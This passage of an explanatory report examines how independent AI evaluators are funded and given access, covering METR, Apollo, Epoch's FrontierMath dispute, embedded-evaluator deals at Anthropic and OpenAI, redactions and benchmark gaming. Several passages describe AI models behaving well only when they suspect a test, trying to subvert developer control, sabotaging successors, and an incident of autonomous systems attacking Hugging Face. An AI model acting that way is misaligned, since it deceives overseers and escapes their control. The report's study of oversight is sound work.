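Only a few organisations can examine a leading AI model in depth, and only a few developers build one, whereas the Gujarat study had between 34 and 42 audit firms working for several hundred factories. An auditor who is assigned to OpenAI this year can therefore expect to be assigned to it again fairly soon.

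The factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the study. A developer that fails the Future of Life Institute's index gets some bad press, so even honest raters might change developers' behaviour less than honest auditors changed the factories'.

### Where the money comes from

Most well-known AI raters are not paid by the companies they rate, at least not for the rating. They rely on a mixture of donations, contracts, membership fees and free use of models, each of which can influence them in a different way.

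#### Donations and free use

METR has one of the strictest funding rules. Its *Why donate?* says that METR "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company ...". METR also states on its website that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies", but this describes its record so far and is not worded as a rule.

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

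METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a fragment of text, so free tokens can be worth a lot to a nonprofit. In December 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, put the cost of running an evaluation at between $1,000 and $10,000 per model. Long tests of agents can cost more. A rater that lost its free tokens could buy them instead, so it depends on developers less for tokens than for access to unreleased models, which money can't always buy.

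A rater that refuses developers' money can still receive money from AI through other donors. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife, Wendy. METR would have to turn down $500 from a junior Google engineer but can take a grant from a fortune made up largely of Google shares. This makes some sense because Google can put pressure on its engineer but not on Schmidt, though both benefit when Google does well.

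The Future of Life Institute has ties to backers of two companies it rates, and the two got opposite results. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and in 2026 its panel gave his company, xAI, a failing grade. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who made his fortune at Skype, co-founded the institute and later led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, which came first in the same index. Anthropic also finished ahead of its main rivals on the Transparency Index, so the result can be explained without Tallinn's stake. The institute's largest gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, and leaves it free to offend almost anyone.

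Few other AI safety nonprofits are in that position. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all the funding it could track. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The share is a rough guess at best, because the article contradicts itself by elsewhere giving the same $336 million as the funder's total for all causes since 2011.

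Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that this had influenced any grant. Its other main example is SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores developers' risk management. Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has also cut the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7. A rater controlled by Anthropic would probably not have made those cuts. SaferAI should still publish a conflict-of-interest policy, which the newsletter says it does not do.

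The problem will grow if Anthropic's seven co-founders keep the promise they made in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. The newsletter values the pledge at up to $37.8 billion. Even a small part of that would far exceed existing budgets in this field, and a nonprofit might then hesitate to publish findings that would lower the value of its donors' shares.

Relying on a few large donors also risks leaving a nonprofit short of money. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The drop looks worse than it was, because American charities often record a grant covering several years as revenue in the year they win it, and Redwood still had $6.5 million in assets. But it spent $2.9 million in 2024, so it could not have continued at that rate for very long without new revenue.

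METR's costs are probably higher. A METR job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, offers between $286,000 and $503,000 a year. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, whose pay alone would total about $10 million a year if they averaged the midpoint of that range. The Audacious Project, a group of donors organised through TED, gave METR about $17 million in 2024, which would cover those salaries for less than two years.

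#### Contracts

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from those organisations outside the contracts. Employees with a financial interest in a company cannot work on its evaluation.

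Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's director, told Pillay in 2024 that it was wrong for philanthropists to subsidise billion-dollar companies, and that the companies should pay because they create the risk. The Gujarat study gives his view some support, since auditors who charged less than the cost of measuring tended not to measure.

Refusing fees that depend on the findings is sensible, but it gives weak protection because a certifier may still favor a client to win the next contract. Credit rating agencies accepted a similar reform in 2008, when New York's attorney general made them charge upfront, but bond sellers still chose which agency to hire.

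Epoch AI, which describes itself as a neutral source of information, is funded by both donations and paid work. Its *Our funding* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024, alongside work for METR and the British government. The list lets readers judge possible conflicts of interest, but it would not show whether Epoch had ever toned down a report.

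The largest contract by far is with Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

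Accenture is also a very large customer of Anthropic and has the biggest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out a test of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be only 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of about $70 billion. But a client that provides little of a firm's revenue can still matter a lot to the people who work with it. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, under 1% of Andersen's revenue, and the partners who handled Enron still had strong reason to keep it happy. The people who evaluate Anthropic will work for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, where this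 contract must matter much more than it does to Accenture as a whole. Accenture also uses Claude Code, and a consultancy that has built its work around a product will be reluctant to announce that the product is unsafe.

#### Fees, grants and investors

MLCommons collects membership fees from companies whose products it measures. Competition among the members makes this less of a concern, because Google's engineers have good reason to object to a test that inflates Microsoft's scores, though they have less reason to object to one that inflates every member's scores.

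University raters can draw on salaries and research grants, which rarely depend on any one score. But grants don't always come from a separate source. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that the US National Science Foundation runs its AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy. Professors can also have their own businesses. Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre behind the Transparency Index, co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for open-weight models. Arena, which began at a university, now has to satisfy venture capital investors.

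### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of about 300 extremely hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private, and the models available at the time solved about 2% of them.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. Pillay's article appeared in *Time* four days later and quoted Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who called the result "far better than our team expected". The article said that Epoch was keeping the problems private but did not mention that OpenAI had paid for them.

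Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only on the day of the o3 announcement, in an acknowledgment added to a new version of its research paper. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to this, and several of the mathematicians said they had not known about OpenAI's role. Some were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

It then emerged that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu, replying for Epoch, said the organization had made a mistake. The contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

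There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its verbal promise not to train on the test. But a company can benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for example by checking which version of a model does best and releasing that one. OpenAI's competitors could not do this. A verbal promise is also a strange way to protect a test whose main selling point was that developers had not seen it.

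Epoch published the terms of the arrangement, promised to be more open with contributors, and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When it produced a harder set of problems in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and withheld some of the material.

The 50 problems are a useful check only for fairly gross cheating. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will usually fall between about 13% and 37%. The check would therefore expose a model that had used memorisation to raise its score on the other problems from 10% to 60%, but not one that had gained five percentage points from OpenAI's early look.

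The best evidence suggests that OpenAI's money didn't change Epoch's findings. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10%, which can't have pleased OpenAI. In exchange for the money, Epoch did stay silent about the funding for about six weeks, though its staff seem to have been honest about everything else. A rater can easily avoid this by refusing any contract that it isn't allowed to mention.

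### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit best known for telling parents which films suit their children, also rates AI products by their risk to young people. It continued to rate OpenAI's products after January 2024, when it announced a partnership with the company to write guidance on AI for families and schools and to help choose family-friendly versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's online store.

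In 2025 Common Sense rated ChatGPT a moderate risk, Google's Gemini products for children and teenagers "high", and Meta's chatbot "unacceptable". It rated Anthropic's Claude better than ChatGPT, which weakens any suspicion that it favored ChatGPT. In November 2025 it also reported that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support.

The two organisations became more closely involved in January 2026, when they merged their separate proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI into one that OpenAI would help to pay for. Common Sense was now rating OpenAI's products while campaigning with the company for a law to govern them.

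Common Sense answers such concerns with a statement, printed with its reviews, that neither a product's makers nor its own funders and partners influence its ratings. This may well be true, but readers have to take it on trust. Common Sense could make the statement more credible by having an outside panel rate OpenAI's products for as long as the partnership lasts.

### The next job

A rater who takes no money from developers may still hope to work for one. The 2025 Transparency Index discloses on its first page that Kevin Klyman, one of its four lead authors, joined Google in October 2025, about two months before publication. Google was one of the companies the index scored.

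Wan and colleagues state that the team had settled every score before he started, that he took no part afterwards, and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed his contributions. Two people scored each answer, so neither could easily have helped Google much alone. The results show no sign of favouritism, as Google's score fell by 6 points from the previous edition, while Anthropic's fell by 5 and OpenAI's by 14.

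The team handled this better than most would have, but its safeguards began only on the day he changed jobs. The temptation to favor a possible employer starts earlier, when a researcher first thinks of applying. A rater could ask staff to declare any job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and stop those staff from scoring that developer. American law goes further for financial audits. If a member of the audit team becomes a client's finance chief within a year of working on the audit, the audit firm generally has to give up that client.

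A rule like that would be expensive for AI raters. Barnes wrote that METR competes with AI developers for staff, and that the developers' fast-rising pay limits its hiring. Researchers who couldn't later work at OpenAI would presumably want even more money, which the rater would have to raise.

Friendships matter as well, and METR at least discloses them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic under the rules for accountants. That may be right, but a strict rule would exclude a large part of the field, since the people who understand these models best have mostly worked, studied or lived with the people who build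 them.

### Would the Gujarat reform work for AI?

Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding, in which developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this would do much alone, because factories that still chose their auditor could have kept shopping for a lenient one. A fund that lets each developer pick its evaluator would likewise change how evaluators are paid but leave the main problem, which is that developers could still shop for leniency.

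Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient rater, but it doesn't remove other business ties between rater and developer. If a lottery had matched Accenture with Anthropic, Accenture would still be one of Anthropic's largest customers. American law restricts what else accountants may sell to the companies they audit. An AI scheme would need similar limits, covering what raters buy from developers as well as what they sell to them. Those limits would rule out many firms, because nearly every large consultancy now uses or resells some developer's models. Excluding them could leave two or three nonprofits in the lottery.

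Government money would make raters less dependent on developers and private donors. METR already receives some, through support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments also buy AI models and seek investment from the companies that build them. A minister who has just announced a developer's new data centre may not want a harsh report about that developer, so funding from several governments would be safer than funding from one.

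The most developed proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh. It combines these ideas, calling for a federal body that would accredit and oversee AI auditors, fund them partly through industry fees, and assign them to audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh would leave the testing to private auditors because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise.

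This scheme is close to the Gujarat design, and its most valuable feature is probably that developers don't choose their auditors. Its weakness is that the fee is optional. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of the factories in the study submitted none in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt. A developer that could leave the scheme after a bad report would have much the same leverage over the clearinghouse that factories had over their auditors. The fee would work better if developers had to pay it, or if they lost something valuable by leaving, such as the right to sell to the government.

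The clearinghouse would also have to decide how to assign auditors. Under the proposal, assignment would be neutral, but not necessarily by lottery. There are good reasons to send biology experts to a model with worrying biology results, but officials who use their judgement to match auditors to developers can be lobbied. A lottery among the auditors qualified for each job would be harder to influence.

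In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to the bonds they graded. The final law replaced the board with a study, even though many people partly blamed the agencies for the financial crisis two years earlier. Bond sellers still choose their own agencies today. Given that history, a similar plan for AI seems unlikely to pass quickly.

Backchecks need no new law. A foundation could pay a university to rerun a random fifth of raters' published tests on the same model versions and publish the differences. When Duflo and colleagues began to backcheck factories that still chose and paid their own auditors, the audit firms that had just been backchecked reported more accurately. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and they had expected backchecks to be weak without the other changes.

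## What are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

A university would need only an ordinary account to rerun raters' published tests. But a developer decides who can read its training records and internal messages, for how long, and how much those readers can make public.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on the launch of AVERI, notes that outside auditors typically have access only to a model's public API, the connection that paying programmers use. They rarely see training data, code or training documentation.

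### What each kind of access can settle

The table lists the main kinds of access, starting with the easiest to get. Each row gives an invented claim that an evaluator could start to check with that kind of access, but not with any of the kinds above it.

| What the evaluator gets | A claim it makes checkable |
|---|---|
| The released model, as a customer | "Our product refuses 99% of requests for help with poisons." |
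| An unreleased model, with black-box access | "The model our own staff use is no better at hacking than the one we sell." |
| A version without safeguards | "Even with the safeguards off, the model could not guide a novice to a nerve agent." |
| The model's raw reasoning | "The model behaved well without noticing that this was a test." |
| The model's weights | "A thief who retrained the model could not bring back the skills we removed." |
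| Training records and earlier versions | "Training never rewarded the model for deceiving us." |
| Company documents and staff | "We monitor all internal use of the model, and somebody reads the alerts." |

Evaluators want a version of the model without safeguards because refusals hide what it can do. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have explained it. That matters a great deal if someone later bypasses the safeguards.

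Evaluators who can read a model's raw reasoning may also find signs that it suspected it was being tested. Many models write out their thinking before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. If the full version mentions that the task looks like a test, the model's good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these included tests of deception, long autonomous tasks and cyberattacks. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks. Its main example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the problem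 arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

Apollo has an interest here because it wants developers to let it in as an evaluator, but its argument still seems right. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers do, and if the model sabotages its successor during that time, the damage is done before launch.

The table ranks access only roughly, since a higher level doesn't always reveal everything a lower one does. An evaluator who had the weights but never spoke to staff might not know that one department was running the model with no monitoring, while one who had fifty interviews but no access to the model would have to trust the company's test scores.

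Documents can also reveal things that testing would not. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR a longer private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

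The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

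### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditors had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, which launched alongside the paper.

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor has limited access, relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about one particular system.
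- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to rely on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company, including how it makes safety decisions.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- AAL-4 is the level at which an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The Decoder reports that the paper calls this "treaty-grade" assurance.

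If a developer claimed that it never trained a model on a certain set of dangerous biology papers, an AAL-1 auditor might ask the company about it, then question the model to see whether the company's answer seemed plausible. At AAL-2, the auditor might read the data logs and question the engineers who prepared them. At AAL-3, she would want to pull the logs from the company's computers herself, in case someone had altered them. At AAL-4, she would also have to establish that there was no second set of logs and no undeclared training run in an undisclosed data centre.

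Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for every developer whose models are within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

A single assurance level may not be enough to describe an audit. The scale combines how deeply an auditor can look, how much she has to trust the company and how much of the company she covers, and these can vary independently. An evaluator might have excellent evidence on one question and none on another. A company could then advertise an "AAL-2 audit" that reached AAL-2 on only one subject, unless the report stated its scope just as prominently. The paper does call for standardised reports that state scope alongside the level of assurance.

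The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all gain work and influence if developers accepted its recommendations. That is a reason to check the paper's argument about why audits are needed, but it has little bearing on whether the levels make sense.

AVERI planned to try some of this itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that its pilot audits would aim "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning that AVERI would show such an audit can be done and leave other organisations to do them in bulk. The Decoder reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. METR would have refused money from those employees. Two developers' agreements with evaluators, both from late 2026, give more detail on how deep access works in practice.

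### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, commits companies to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first project at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

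Anthropic announced the wider arrangement in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto what it publishes. Anthropic acknowledges that other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

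The first big report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain and that it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The report opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers speed up.

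METR handled Anthropic's redactions about as well as it could have. It had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

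Readers still can't check the reasoning. They can debate the numbers that were published, such as an estimate that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of tests were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached different conclusions from the same evidence, and the public has seen only one interpretation.

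### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei with a similar promise on 12 September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

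Each organisation has its own subject:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI is giving them selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and access to researchers who can explain them.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second project to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
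- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since a firm that mainly helps a developer's engineers is closer to a supplier than to an auditor. Goodfire's results could still make the models safer.

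*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

#### Who may talk to whom

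The rules on talking to OpenAI employees have drawn some of the sharpest criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to do so (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

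Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the monitoring system was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer had said.

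This has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and a safety report should not rest on gossip. But interviews are most useful for finding out what to look for, as Von Arx says, and employees are less likely to volunteer an embarrassing fact if their employer has to join the conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

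### The terms side by side

| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | A set subject for each organisation; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Any non-public information, in the November report; METR may disclose that this happened and whether it mattered | Confidential or non-public information; Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect |
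| Delay | METR published a week after its first project ended | OpenAI sees Transluce's report before release, and can ask assessors for delays |
| Veto | None over METR's publications | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Exit | Amodei promised "ongoing" access, which Anthropic can end | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months |

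The redaction clauses are more alike than the publicity suggests. Apollo does have one written protection worth copying, which bars OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This will be hard to enforce, because nearly every unfavourable finding about an unreleased model also contains confidential information.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Even a broad right to redact is better than this older arrangement, because the evaluator can publish information unless the company objects, and can tell readers about the objection.

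The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in either arrangement, because the main reason for putting evaluators inside a company is that some dangers arise before release. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, it cannot tell the public while the model stays internal.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will at least reach people with authority. It can also take disputes directly to the committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with full reports for boards and shorter ones for the public. The value of sharing the findings with the committee depends on whether it acts on them.

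METR has better terms on scope, because a team with general access can follow a clue into a part of the company that nobody had planned to examine. But broad access is of little use without people to use it. METR's first project at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Apollo's team will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, if all six members work full time, on a much narrower set of questions. It is quite possible that Apollo will produce the more thorough answer despite its more restricted access.

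### Why developers hold things back

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

The first reason is hard to dispute in the clearest cases. If a report proved that a model's safeguards were weak by printing the prompts that defeat them, anyone planning an attack could use those prompts. The evaluator can usually publish the success rate and leave out the method.

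Trade secrets are a harder case, because the public partly shares the company's interest in keeping them. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace of research, publishing the details could help every competitor do the same, which people who worry about the speed of AI development should not want. But a developer could use the same argument to redact nearly anything interesting about how it builds models. METR will also soon hold secrets belonging to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rivals, and each will want to be sure that its secrets don't reach the other.

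Evaluators can also be hacked. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

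METR's own precautions are fairly elaborate. In February, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, a small nonprofit will find it hard to match the defences of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a good reason to make evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as both companies now do, but a much weaker reason to restrict what they can look at there.

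#### Is a trusted verdict enough?

Apollo and the researcher Ajeya Cotra disagree about what evaluators should do with this evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, much as auditors do in other high-stakes industries. The four parts of Apollo's work at OpenAI follow this plan. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

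Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour because training taught it to game such tests. She thinks the evidence itself should be public, because the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

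If evaluators had an accepted method, readers could trust a verdict without seeing the material behind it, as they trust a laboratory's report on a coffee maker. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence for Cotra's side, because even people who had read all the material were unsure what it meant. When experts are that uncertain, other experts need to see the material too.

But full publication isn't currently available, and until it is, Apollo's approach has a practical advantage. A specific counterexample can embarrass a developer that has committed itself to a specific claim. Redaction also does less damage to a report on a narrow claim, since readers learn a lot from "we found three attempts" even without the transcripts.

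### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI said it had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the complaint against him concerned how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement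 on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information with it without permission, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Settling the question would require the investigation's findings.

The effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. An OpenAI engineer who gets a question from METR now knows that a colleague lost his job in a dispute that, by his account, was about talking to METR. She will probably check with a lawyer first, or say less. The approved lists in the November agreements have some value here because employees on them know they are allowed to talk, but they don't help a worried employee who isn't listed.

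### Does dependence on access make evaluators milder?

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so Anthropic can't threaten its income directly. But METR could not have written its November report without access from Anthropic, and because it is known for its inside knowledge of AI companies, it would lose much of its influence if they shut it out. A bank, by contrast, can't turn away government examiners. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

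Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An evaluator who wanted to be invited back could also stop asking for a document after the first refusal, or accept a scope that left out the most sensitive team, and nobody outside would know that she had held back.

Developers could get mild reports by choosing lenient evaluators, even if every evaluator reports honestly. Among ten equally honest evaluators, some will be harder to satisfy than others. If developers keep inviting back the three who are easiest to satisfy, the published reports will be milder than the profession's overall opinion. Rules about personal integrity can't fix this, because the evaluators have done nothing wrong, though the developer may have.

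METR's record is some evidence against the worry. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR 2026). Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. METR then disclosed the redactions at the top of its next major report.

This shows that a developer will sometimes tolerate a harsh evaluator, at least one as well known as METR. Anthropic had good reason to, since praise is more credible when it comes from an evaluator that also criticizes. But criticism of a report's reasoning does a company little harm. A finding that forced it to cancel a launch would do far more, and none of these arrangements has yet publicly produced one.

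Anthropic would find it embarrassing to revoke METR's access after promising that it would be ongoing, which gives METR some leverage. A short pilot gives an evaluator much less protection. If Transluce published a critical report, OpenAI could let the six-week pilot run out and say that its priorities had changed. A commitment of two or three years, with a duty to publish the reasons for ending it early, would make it much harder to drop an evaluator quietly and would place very little burden on an honest developer.

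Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If the first report is critical and the second assessment goes ahead with wider access, that would be better evidence of independence than anything in the current contracts.

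## How can developers raise a score without improving the model?

A rater with good access and no conflicts of interest can still publish a misleading score, because a developer can raise the score without improving the model. Teachers do something similar when they drill pupils in past exam papers. The best-documented cases in AI come from Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

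### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength, because counting wins would be unfair to models that face stronger opponents. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that A wins a vote against B is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

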